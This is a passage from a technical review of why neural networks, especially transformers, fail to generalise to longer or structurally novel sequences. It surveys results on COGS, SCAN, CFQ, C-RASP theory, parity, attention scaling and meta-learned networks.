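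Other evidence suggests that longer training helps. Csordás and colleagues found that the original COGS experiments had stopped training too soon. Accuracy on the random development set was already close to 100%, so further training seemed unnecessary, but continuing it raised accuracy on the generalisation test from 35% to 65%. COGS mostly tests new combinations, but they also found a gain on a length test in PCFG, a dataset of instructions for rearranging lists. Training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25, along with some smaller changes, raised accuracy on longer sequences from 50% to 65%.

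The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if performance on long sequences rises and then falls during training. Vasylenko and colleagues saw both stages. The small models on PCFG may have only reached the first, since their accuracy was still increasing when training ended. Performance at familiar lengths is a poor guide to when the peak occurs, so researchers who use a random development set to decide when to stop training may stop too early or too late.

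### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention is the step in which a transformer computes how much each earlier token should affect the current one. It gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In a longer text, more tokens share the same total.

Suppose one token out of n is relevant and its score is higher than all the others by g. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

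If the relevant token's attention score exceeds every other token's by g = 5, softmax gives it 60% of the weight among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. The model may still score it highest by the same margin in a longer sequence, but the irrelevant tokens together get most of the weight.

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. If the factor is proportional to the logarithm of the length, a gap of 5 at 100 tokens becomes 7.5 at 1,000, and the relevant token keeps about 64% of the weight. Vasylenko and colleagues tested a version in which the factor also depends on the input. They trained SmolLM3 further on 8,000-token texts, with VPAD, and then had it learn a task from many examples in the prompt.

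| Prompt length (tokens) | Ordinary attention | Scaled attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 4.2 points |
| 32,000 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 5.5 points |
| 128,000 | 66.1 | 74.1 | 8.0 points |
| 512,000 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 8.2 points |

The gain roughly doubled between the shortest and longest prompts, as one would expect if attention spreads too thinly over long texts. Both models already used dropout, so scaling must correct something that dropout does not. But scaling also helped at the training length, so part of the gain is unrelated to longer texts.

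The scores rose with length in this task because longer prompts contained more examples to learn from, although they also contained more tokens to ignore.

### Can length be separated from complexity?

Longer sequences usually contain more information, so a model might fail on them because they are more complex. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) compared sequences of similar complexity but different lengths in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*. They expected looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times, to help with complex patterns.

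Gong and colleagues generated sequences from three symbols, using fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which. They trained models to predict the last symbol of four-symbol sequences, then tested them on longer ones. They measured each sequence's complexity by its total surprisal and separately reported accuracy on the longer sequences that were no more complex than the most complex training sequence.

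| Sequence length | Share of sequences within the training range of complexity | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (training) | 100% | 69.25% | 72.29% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 52.83% | 62.78% |
| 11 | 64.5% | 55.57% | 70.28% |

On sequences of 8 symbols, the standard model lost 16 points and the looped model lost 10, even though the sequences were within the familiar range of complexity. At 11 symbols, the standard model was still down 14 points, while the looped model had almost recovered. No sequences of 14 or more symbols were simple enough to compare.

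These figures suggest that length lowers accuracy even when complexity does not increase, and that some designs are less affected. But the measure of complexity is a weak control. Total surprisal tends to grow with length, so a sequence of 11 symbols can stay under the limit only if its symbols are more predictable on average. That could explain why accuracy rose between lengths 8 and 11. Gong and colleagues suggest another reason why accuracy did not fall steadily with length. The longer sequences repeat the same cycle of rules, so they give the model more examples of the pattern.

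The cycle also creates a confound. Three sets of probabilities govern the three steps in a training sequence, and the model always predicts a symbol that depends on the third set. If the sets repeat in order, the last symbol of a sequence of 8 or 11 depends on the first set. The models would then be tested on a kind of prediction they were never trained to make, which could lower their accuracy even if length made no difference. Test sequences of 7 or 10 would avoid this because their last symbol would depend on the third set.

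## Which tasks can a transformer learn on short inputs and carry to longer ones?

Transformers can learn some tasks on short inputs and do them almost as well on much longer ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that the prompt "2 5" requires the output "2 3 4 5". A model trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. The rule for the next number is the same at every length: stop if the last number matches the end number in the prompt, and otherwise add one. But transformers trained in the ordinary way on addition, or on deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, did badly on inputs only ten tokens longer than their training examples.

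Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, define length generalisation strictly. A model trained on sequences of up to N tokens must give the correct answer for every sequence the task can produce, whatever its length. They prove that restricted versions of transformers and recurrent networks can meet this standard, given unlimited and sufficiently varied training data. No experiment can test every length, so most studies test for high accuracy at two to twelve times the training length.

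Infinitely many rules agree with f on every string of up to N tokens but differ from it on longer strings, just as different stopping rules fit SCAN's short commands equally well. Whether a transformer trained on the short strings also computes f on longer ones depends on which rule the training process tends to produce.

### Short programs for transformers

Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, when programs are written in a language suited to transformers. For this language, they adapted RASP, a small programming language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced as a simplified description of what a transformer computes. Each line of a RASP program either applies the same calculation at every position or, like attention, lets each position select other positions that meet a condition and average their values.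 RASP has no loops or branches, because a loop can run any number of times and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, also restricts the use of position numbers.

Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for it, and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths. To see why the last condition matters, suppose a model has to find the most common symbol in a string, and that symbol comes first in every training string. A program that only reads the first symbol would fit the data and be shorter than one that counts.

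The experiments matched the conjecture well. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols as tasks that have RASP-L programs and on which transformers generalise. Transformers generalise poorly on addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, which have no known RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues got transformers to generalise on parity and addition by changing how the model received the input and wrote out its working, so that a short program existed.

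The "no known program" criterion is weak because Zhou and colleagues counted a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it, and someone else might have found one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that RASP-L lacks a full formal definition, which makes it difficult to prove that a task has no program.

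### Majority and parity

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet some condition, compares sums of these counts with fixed numbers, and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not".

The majority task is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. The parity task, as defined here, is to decide whether the number of a's is even. The table shows the answers to both as the string "abaab" grows.

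| String so far | a's minus b's | More a's than b's? | Even number of a's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | No |
| ab | 0 | No | No |
| aba | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| abaa | 2 | Yes | No |
| abaab | 1 | Yes | No |

Majority needs a single comparison, (number of a's) − (number of b's) ≥ 1, which works for five symbols or five million.

For parity, a C-RASP program can count the a's but has no test for whether the count is even. It could compare the count with a list of the even numbers from 0 to 40. This program would be right on every string of up to 41 symbols and wrong on a string of 42 a's. Nearly all random strings of 500 a's and b's contain more than 40 a's, so it would almost always answer "odd" and be right about half the time. Longer strings need a longer list, so no fixed list works at every length.

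*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) describes C-RASP in terms of algebra and shows that no C-RASP program can solve any task built on a non-trivial finite group, which is a finite set of operations that can all be undone. Parity is the smallest example, since reading one "a" changes the count from even to odd and reading another changes it back. Majority uses the integers, an infinite group, which C-RASP allows. Majority is therefore easier to carry to longer strings than parity, even though it needs an unlimited count and parity has only two states to track.

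### From conjecture to theorem

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem about an infinite series of transformers, each with room for more tokens than the last. The transformer with room for n tokens must be correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From those that meet this condition, the learner picks the simplest or nearly the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every large enough n, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens.

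The proof relies on the simplicity measure, which leaves only finitely many algorithms for the learner to choose from. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once n/2 exceeds the largest of these lengths, the learner has ruled out all the wrong ones.

This learner differs greatly from ordinary training, which uses a sample of strings and doesn't search for the simplest transformer that fits them. Huang and colleagues argue that, with the usual starting weights, the part of their measure that penalises attention between distant positions is already small. The theorem also gives no figure for how large n must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the basic guarantee is for transformers without positional information, while an extended version of C-RASP covers absolute positions.

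### A test on 125 languages

The theorem assumes an ideal learner, so experiments are needed to show how well it applies to real models. The algebraic work by Yang, Veseli and colleagues includes the broadest test, on 125 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Their procedure decides from a regular language's definition whether it belongs to C-RASP, so they can make the prediction without first training a model.

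GPT-2-style transformers were trained on 10,000 strings per language, each at most 50 symbols long, to report the machine's state after every symbol, and then tested on strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed on the others, usually soon after 50 symbols.

Even very similar languages can differ in whether transformers carry what they learn on short strings to longer ones. In one language, the valid strings are chains of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa"; in another, they are chains of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers' results on the two diverged sharply on longer strings, and a running total of a's minus b's may explain why. In the first language, the total falls below zero only inside "bbaa", where it reaches −2 exactly once per block. A program can therefore check that the total has reached −2 as often as it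 has fallen below zero.

In the second language, both blocks take the total above zero, but only "aabb" takes it to 2. The total rises above zero twice and reaches 2 twice in both the valid string "aabbaabb" and the invalid string "abaababb", so a similar check can't separate them. By the algebraic criterion, no C-RASP program recognises this language at every length.

The reported successes look somewhat more impressive than they are. For each language, the researchers chose the model size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 sets of starting weights until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. The headline results come from the best of those runs. They show that ordinary training can find a solution that generalises, but not that it usually does. The failures are more convincing because even the best runs failed on languages outside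 C-RASP. The models also had no positional information, unlike most language models.

### How long must the training strings be?

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, ask how long training strings must be for a learner to generalise to all longer ones. They assume ideal conditions, in which the learner knows a limit on the size of the program it must learn, sees every string of up to N symbols with its correct label, and can try every program within the limit. N is sufficient if any two programs within the limit that label some string differently also label some string of at most N symbols differently.

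For simple programs, N is modest. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chen, Ma and Li, which implies that N for majority grows only with the square of the largest constant allowed in the program. For C-RASP programs with two or more layers, a sufficient N always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of each size, but no algorithm can calculate one from the size of the program.

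The proof uses equations such as x² + y² = z³, whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues can write a two-layer program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none if it doesn't. If N were computable, a computer could find out whether the equation has a solution by testing every string up to length N. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every such equation.

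Real transformers round their numbers, which makes the problem more manageable. If a transformer also rounds inside attention, we can calculate a sufficient training length N, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the model's size. For example, the rule "accept strings with at least 1,048,576 a's" has a short program, because the threshold takes only 21 binary digits to write down. But every shorter string gets the answer "no", so training strings must reach that length to distinguish this rule from "always answer no". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring the length of strings in a compressed form.

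The learner here has every advantage, so if it can't learn a task from short strings, ordinary training can't either. Ordinary training may still fail on tasks that this learner can learn. The bounds also describe the worst programs of a given size, and most benchmark tasks are probably much easier. Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for very long training strings may help explain why trained transformers generalise only partly, for instance from 50 symbols to 150 but not indefinitely. For a task like majority, imperfect training and limited precision seem more likely causes, and Zhou and colleagues expected some decline for those reasons.

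Making the model larger may not help with longer inputs. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition, and none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits, however, could carry over to 60.

### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also considers how many training strings a model needs. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. With a 15-letter alphabet, no string shorter than 15 letters can contain them all. If every letter is equally likely at each position, a million strings of length 15 would include about three that do, while ten strings of length 50 would include about six.

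Their bound for the error on longer strings has the form

error ≤ B / (N × a(K))

N is the number of training strings, and K is the longest training length. B grows with the size of the models, and a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a random string of K symbols is long enough for every stage of the task to occur. Doubling the number of strings halves the bound. A small increase in K can make a(K) many times larger, until it approaches 1 and extra length stops helping. Below a certain length, a(K) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

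Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. To match the theory, they kept only the runs that got every training example right. When the training strings were longer, far fewer of them were needed, as the bound predicts.

The theory assumes learners that fit the training data perfectly, including one that draws random weights until it finds a set that fits. Its constants are too large to give useful numbers for a real model, and its class of low-precision transformers can't compute majority. It does show that a model can fail a length split because of its training data. If the cutoff is too low, the training strings may contain almost no evidence of the rule that the test requires.

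### Parity and recurrent networks

Parity suits recurrent networks, whose internal state only has to switch between two values. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent networks with transformers on addition modulo m, where the total returns to zero each time it reaches m. Parity is the case where m = 2. Some models gave only the final total, some wrote all the running totals after reading the input, and some gave a running total at every input token.

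At twice the training length, every transformer scored below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means chance, including those that had learned the task at the training lengths. Recurrent networks that gave a total at every token scored 1.00 on parity in every setting. Those that wrote the totals afterwards scored at most 0.18, so success depends on the form of training as well as the design of the network.

The transformers also reused little of what they learned at one length when learning another. On addition modulo 5 with written-out totals, a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples to learn all the lengths as a set of separate transformers, each learning one length, needed in total.

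*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) tested a network that combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one summary of the whole string remains. All models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, and the table gives their average accuracy on strings of 41 to 500. The transformer uses ALiBi, a relative position encoding that weakens attention to distant tokens.

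| Task | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | Pairwise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check brackets nested up to 2 deep | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Check brackets nested up to 4 deep | 96.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Check brackets nested up to 12 deep | 84.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Identify the first symbol, out of four kinds | 40.3% | 61.4% | 100.0% |
| Parity | 49.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

If a task is in C-RASP, some kinds of transformer can generalise on it, but not necessarily all. A C-RASP program can solve the first-symbol task by finding the position where the count of symbols so far is 1. The transformer still did badly on it, perhaps because ALiBi makes the first symbol hard to attend to in a long string. A transformer that used randomised rotary positions instead scored 79.5%.

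The pairwise network scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks in the study. The other three tasks used brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 deep. Accuracy on the 6-deep task rose from 98.5% to 100% when the training strings were up to 60 symbols long, and accuracy on the other two reached at least 99.9% with strings of up to 100 symbols.

Pert and colleagues think the short strings contained too few of the combinations the network needed to learn. To combine two pieces of a string correctly, the network has to represent the effect of each piece, such as how many brackets it leaves open. In the 6-deep task, many combinations of effects that appear in strings of about 500 symbols hardly ever appear in strings of 10 to 40. Longer training strings also narrow the gap between the training and test lengths, so the improvement alone doesn't prove this explanation.

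### One correction does not fit every task

The same increase in length did not lower the transformer's accuracy on brackets nested two deep, but reduced it to chance on parity. The average score on a benchmark that mixes such tasks can hide this difference. Suppose a model gets every short item right, and on long items scores 100% on half the tasks and 50% on the other half. Its average falls from 100% on short items to 75% on long ones. Correcting for length by adding 25 points to every long-item score would give an impossible 125% on the first half of the tasks and only 75% on the second. A regression with one length term for all the tasks makes the same mistake, because it assumes that length affects every task equally.

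Comparing items of similar length avoids this mistake but does not remove every effect of length. If a transformer learns each length largely separately, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found on modular addition, its accuracy at a given length depends on how many training examples have that length. Two length-controlled splits of the same task could then give different scores because one has more long training examples, even though training and test lengths match within each split.

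Researchers can often use C-RASP to predict whether length will matter for an exactly defined task such as parity. Questions about databases or pairs of English sentences have no such definition, so researchers have to measure accuracy at several lengths for each task and each model.

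## Do tests of compositional generalisation measure structure or length?

Tests of compositional generalisation measure both structure and length, in proportions that vary by test. Some failures mostly disappear once a model has trained on long enough sequences. Others remain even when the examples a model gets wrong have the same number of words as those it gets right.

### Which predicts failure better, length or new combinations?

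Keysers and colleagues designed CFQ so that they could measure how new the combinations in a test set are. A program generates each question and its database query by applying rules from a set of 443, and records which rules it used and how it combined them. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and a group of combined rules a compound. They argue that a good test of compositional generalisation has nearly the same mix of atoms in the training and test sets but very different mixes of compounds.

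They measure the difference between two mixes as

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1 − α)

where p is the share of an atom or compound in the training set, q is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. Both divergences run from 0 to 1. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

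Suppose a dataset has only two compounds, and the second makes up 90% of the test set. If it makes up 10% of the training set, the compound divergence is 0.15. If it never occurs in training, the divergence rises to 0.87. With α at 0.5, the increase would be much smaller, from 0.40 to 0.68.

Keysers and colleagues built hard test splits using a search that adds examples one at a time to the training or test set, making compound divergence as large as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. They then trained an LSTM and two kinds of transformer from scratch. On CFQ, average accuracy fell from 97–99% on a random split to 15–19% on these splits. On SCAN, it fell from about 100% to between 1% and 6%.

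The search does not take length into account. In the table, the length ratio is the average output length in the training set divided by the average in the test set, so a ratio below 1 means the test outputs are longer on average.

| Split | CFQ, compound divergence | CFQ, length ratio | SCAN, compound divergence | SCAN, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| By output length | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
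| Maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.69–0.71 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.63–0.76 |

In the splits with maximum compound divergence, the test outputs are 19% to 37% longer than the training outputs on CFQ, and 32% to 58% longer on SCAN. The low accuracy could therefore come partly from length.

Keysers and colleagues checked this on CFQ with splits whose compound divergence ranged from zero to the maximum in steps of 0.1. They calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy between splits that a linear fit accounts for. R² was 0.81 to 0.88 for compound divergence and 0.11 to 0.22 for the length ratios of inputs and outputs.

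The comparison favours compound divergence because most of the splits were built to cover its full range, while length varied mainly as a side effect. A property that changes little between splits cannot explain much of the variation in accuracy, even if a large change in it would greatly affect accuracy. The low R² for length suggests that the modest length differences in these splits are not the main cause of failure, but it does not show that length has no effect.

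A larger difference in length did seem to matter. In CFQ's split by output length, the training outputs are half as long as the test outputs, and accuracy was lower than the compound divergence of 0.18 would predict. Keysers and colleagues suggest that the difference in length and a slightly higher atom divergence of 0.033 made this split harder. SCAN's length split mixes length and structure more heavily. Its compound divergence is 0.44, which fits the earlier observation that most of its test commands contain a phrase missing from training.

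The models' errors on CFQ are also ambiguous. On one of the splits with maximum compound divergence, all three models made more errors on longer sequences, and their wrong outputs were about 20% too short. This could mean that the models stopped early, but their most common mistake was to leave out a clause, which shortens the query whatever the reason for the omission. For example, when asked "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best model ignored "female".

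Compound divergence gives one number for a whole split, so it can't identify which test examples a model will get wrong. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, try to predict errors on individual examples. They treat a program as a tree in which each function is the parent of its arguments. A local structure is a small connected piece of the tree, such as a parent and one child or two neighbouring children. In `count(find(dog))`, the pairs `count`–`find` and `find`–`dog` are both local structures.

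Under their rule, an example is hard if its program contains a local structure that never occurred in training and resembles nothing that did. Two structures resemble each other if they have the same shape and differ in one symbol, and the symbols that differ tend to have the same neighbours. If `exists` and `most` have the same parents and share one of their two children, their similarity is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Each structure in the test program gets the similarity of its closest match in training, and the lowest of these values is the program's easiness score.

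Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and BART, another pretrained text-to-text model, on many splits that hold out whole program patterns. On 93% to 96% of the test examples, at least three of the four models gave the right answer or at least three gave a wrong one. Difficulty therefore depends much more on the example and the training set than on the model.

They compared their rule with one based on length, which scores a program as easier the shorter it is relative to the longest training program. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher easiness score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give an AUC of about 50%.

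| Dataset | Local structures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| COVR (artificial questions about images) | 93.3% | 49.7% |
| Overnight, artificial wording | 91.0% | 45.9% |
| Overnight, human wording | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Schema2QA (artificial questions about people) | 81.6% | 43.4% |
| ATIS (air travel) | 81.4% | 47.4% |

The figures for local structures are slightly inflated because they use the best of three structure sizes for each dataset. With only the smallest structures, the range is 68% to 93%, still far better than length, which was no better than guessing on any dataset. However, the splits hold out program patterns rather than long programs, so few test programs are likely to be much longer than everything in training. The result therefore mainly concerns lengths found in the training data.

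The position of the errors also suggests a structural cause. One COVR program requires `exists` as an argument of `or`, a pair missing from training. All four models wrote the long first argument correctly and made their first mistake where `exists` should have come. Among wrong answers to COVR questions that needed such a pair, 76.5% had their first mistake where the pair should have been completed. On the other datasets, the figure was 28% to 45%.

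Bogin and colleagues also created splits that withhold parent–child pairs from training. When they removed a pair and all similar pairs, average accuracy was 19.7% on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight, compared with 94.6% and 54.2% on splits by program pattern. When they left half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy was 92.6% and 38.6%. Across whole splits, their easiness score also correlated better with accuracy than a version of compound divergence did. With only pairs, the correlation on COVR was 0.79 for the easiness score and 0.36 for compound divergence, and on Overnight it was 0.84 and 0.60.

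### Adding length without new structure

In the original COGS experiments, Kim and Linzen found accuracy near zero on deeply nested sentences, whether the nesting was of clauses such as "that Noah knew" or phrases such as "in the bottle on the table". By the rule of local structures, these sentences should be easy. The training data already includes sentences such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", which has a clause inside a clause, and a twelfth layer attaches to the eleventh just as the second attaches to the first.

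Training sentences have at most two layers of nesting and the depth tests begin at three, but the tests also require longer outputs, up to 480 tokens compared with 153 in training. In 90.3% of the errors on these tests, the model ended its output too soon. The few correct answers were all for sentences with three layers, and none was longer than 120 tokens, which is within the training range.

Kim and Linzen nevertheless thought that nesting added a difficulty of its own. An LSTM scored 68% on ordinary test sentences with outputs of more than 95 tokens, but only 2% on deeply nested phrases. This comparison does not control for length, because outputs in the depth tests can be several times longer than 95 tokens. The transformer scored 13% on the long ordinary sentences and almost nothing on the nested ones, a difference too small to be much evidence about nesting.

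Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) separated length from depth in *ReCOGS* by changing the training data. They noticed that length matters in COGS for a reason unrelated to meaning. COGS's logical forms give each person, thing or event a number, the position of the corresponding word in the sentence. If the highest number in training is 47, a model has never learned to write 48, which a longer sentence may require. The numbers are arbitrary, since renumbering them consistently would leave the meaning unchanged.

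Wu and colleagues therefore joined existing training examples end to end. "Emma ate a cake" and "A cat rolled Lina" become one input, and the numbers in the second logical form increase to match the new word positions. The joined example is longer and uses higher numbers, but is nested no more deeply than the originals. They added between 256 and 3,072 of these examples to a training set of about 24,000 and trained each model 20 times.

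Before the change, their transformer scored 0.4% on nested clauses and 8.4% on nested phrases. With the joined examples, both the transformer and an LSTM scored far above the best published results of 25% and 35%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the near-total failure on nested clauses came largely from a lack of long training sequences.

Each number in a COGS logical form has two redundant symbols in front of it. Removing them shortens the logical form of "Liam held the boy beside a table" from 53 tokens to 39. Shortening the outputs this way helped with words in new grammatical roles but did not significantly improve accuracy on deeper nesting, which seems to depend instead on how long the outputs are compared with those in training.

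Joining examples gives the model practice with late positions, high numbers and long outputs at the same time. Late positions are unlikely to be the whole problem, because T5, which uses relative positions, scored 0% on nested clauses after fine-tuning on the original data.

A later result suggests that long training examples do not remove all of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues' revised dataset, ReCOGS, includes the joined examples. One variant, ReCOGS_pos, keeps the numbering by word position. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, trained Wu and colleagues' transformer on this variant 20 times. The model averaged 52.4% on nested clauses and 40.2% on nested phrases. The scoring was more lenient than in COGS because it accepted any consistent numbering and any order of the terms.

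Scores of 40% to 52% are far above the original scores, but the models still get about half of the nested sentences wrong. The remaining errors could come from depth, although ReCOGS_pos also differs from COGS in other ways. Its logical forms list all the nouns first, so a model has to collect every noun from a deeply nested sentence before it writes the first verb. The joined examples may also include too few sequences as long as the longest test items. Comparing joined and nested sentences of the same length in the same format would help separate these causes.

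Even a perfect score on deeper nesting would be weak evidence that a model had learned structure. Bruns wrote a program for the task in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute. The program matches each sentence against 19 flat patterns, such as a noun followed by a verb and another noun, and writes the logical form one token at a time. It has no rule for building phrases from smaller ones, yet it scored 100% on both kinds of nesting, up to twelve deep.

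Each new layer of nesting in COGS comes at the end of the sentence, so a program can repeat the same step for each one. If a clause came in the middle, as in "The cat that the dog chased slept", the program would have to return to the unfinished main clause. Deeper nesting in COGS is therefore hard to distinguish from a longer chain of familiar pieces, so the depth tests come close to being tests of length.

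### Changing structure without adding length

Bruns also found a failure in ReCOGS_pos that a difference in length cannot explain. The test changed only the word order of training sentences, so that a phrase describing the thing given described the recipient instead. "Emma gave the girl the cake on the plate" would become "Emma gave the girl on the plate the cake". Both sentences have nine words, and their logical forms have the same number of terms. Ten trained transformers averaged only 13% on the reordered sentences, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

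Errors on a similar test suggest a reason. When a phrase follows the subject, as in "The girl on the boat ate", the models tend to treat the noun nearest the verb as the subject, in this case the boat. This accounted for 97% of the errors in which the only mistake was who did the action. Bruns's program needed a special rule to ignore nouns that follow a preposition, and the transformers apparently had not learned one.

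Equal length does not rule out every superficial cause. In the original COGS training data, phrases such as "on the plate" follow only objects, which usually come late in the sentence, so the words in these phrases always get fairly high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some of the phrases to the front of training sentences and inserted a few meaningless "um"s to shift the position numbers. After these changes, the transformer's accuracy on sentences where such a phrase follows the subject rose from 0% to 20.5%.

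When they instead added training examples in which a different kind of phrase modified subjects as well as objects, accuracy rose to 82.7% in the easier version of the test. They also question whether the original test is fair, because a learner who has seen the tested kind of phrase only after objects could reasonably conclude that it isn't allowed after subjects.

An artificial language gives researchers tighter control over both length and structure. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) studied a method that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 as evidence that ordinary neural networks can generalise systematically. The method, meta-learning, trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task is a tiny invented language with four words for colours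 and three function words that repeat or rearrange them. The network receives 14 worked examples and must translate new phrases without further training.

The networks trained on 100,000 such languages, and no phrase or answer had more than eight tokens. On new phrases from 200 further languages, a small transformer scored 95.2% and an LSTM 87.8%. The test languages contain little new structure, because 178 of the 200 use three rule types that had already occurred together in training. Most of the phrases are also short, and about three quarters contain at most one function word.

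Accuracy fell as the phrases grew longer, even within the trained range. Between phrases of two tokens and phrases of eight, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. To check whether the longer phrases simply came from harder languages, Willkomm and colleagues compared lengths within the same 293 languages, with the same worked examples throughout. The transformer's accuracy still fell from 92.7% at three tokens to 67.1% at eight.

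The decline also occurred without function words, when the network only had to replace each word with its colour in the same order. The transformer scored 64.0% on phrases of eight words of several kinds, but 98.8% when the phrase was a single word repeated eight times. The difficulty therefore seems to come less from the number of tokens than from keeping many different ones in order.

Long answers were not difficult in themselves. Some function words turn one or two colour words into an answer of up to eight colours. The transformer scored at least 94% on these phrases at every answer length from two to eight, even though rules with eight-colour answers are very rare in training. So the effect of length on accuracy depends on whether the input or the output is long, and on what the long sequence contains.

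Only about 8% of training phrases had six or more tokens, so the decline on long inputs may be partly due to limited training on them. For T5 and BART, by contrast, length did not predict failure within the range seen in training, possibly because those models are much larger and were pretrained on a great deal of text.

Length almost completely explains the failures on answers longer than eight tokens. The transformer never wrote an answer of more than eight tokens. When given the first eight tokens of a longer correct answer, it stopped with a probability of at least 98%. It failed even to copy worked examples with answers longer than eight tokens, although its input contained the full answer. It copied at least 85% of the examples whose inputs had nine or ten tokens.

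The networks also had trouble when a function word produced fewer colours than in training, where every function word produced at least two. When a new function word returned only the colour of the word before it, the transformers wrote that colour twice in at least 95% of the simplest cases and got none of them right.

Within the trained range, accuracy can differ greatly between phrases of the same length. In the table, f swaps whatever is on either side of it, and g leaves the order unchanged. Numbers replace the letters a to f in the examples of a single swap to avoid confusion.

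| Seven-token phrase | Example | Answer length | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap, with a single word on one side | 1 f 2 3 4 5 6 | 6 | 74–78% |
| One swap, with several words on both sides | 1 2 3 f 4 5 6 | 6 | 36–51% |
| Three swaps | 1 f 2 f 3 f 4 | 4 | 100% |
| A swap, an unchanged order and a swap | 1 f 2 g 3 f 4 | 4 | 0% |

The first two kinds of phrase use the same rule and have the same input and output lengths, so they differ only in how the words are divided around the function word. Accuracy is at least 23 points lower when both sides have several words than when one side has a single word. Three versions of the transformer that Lake and Baroni released showed the same pattern.

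The last two kinds of phrase are a stronger test. The worked examples in this experiment always included f and g alone and in both mixed orders, and together they left only one correct answer. The network reproduced every worked example. It also translated the first half of the difficult phrase, "1 f 2 g 3", correctly as 2 3 1 every time. When the first half was already worked out, as in "2 3 1 f 4", it gave the correct answer, 4 2 3 1, 98.8% of the time. But it never translated the whole phrase correctly, and about 80% of its answers were 4 3 2 1, as if g were another swap.

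Neither length nor the number of function words can explain the difference, since the network solves three swaps perfectly. Almost all its wrong answers had the right colours in the wrong order, so it wasn't stopping early. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network reuses patterns from its training instead of applying the rules. Lake and Baroni had said the method would work only on tasks similar to those in training, which would explain the failures beyond eight tokens. It explains the failure on this phrase less well, because the phrase's length, rules and worked examples are all within the trained range.

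These networks are very small, and Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their own versions only once, though the released transformers failed on the same phrase. The results show that a structural failure can persist when length is matched exactly, but not how often this would happen in a large language model.

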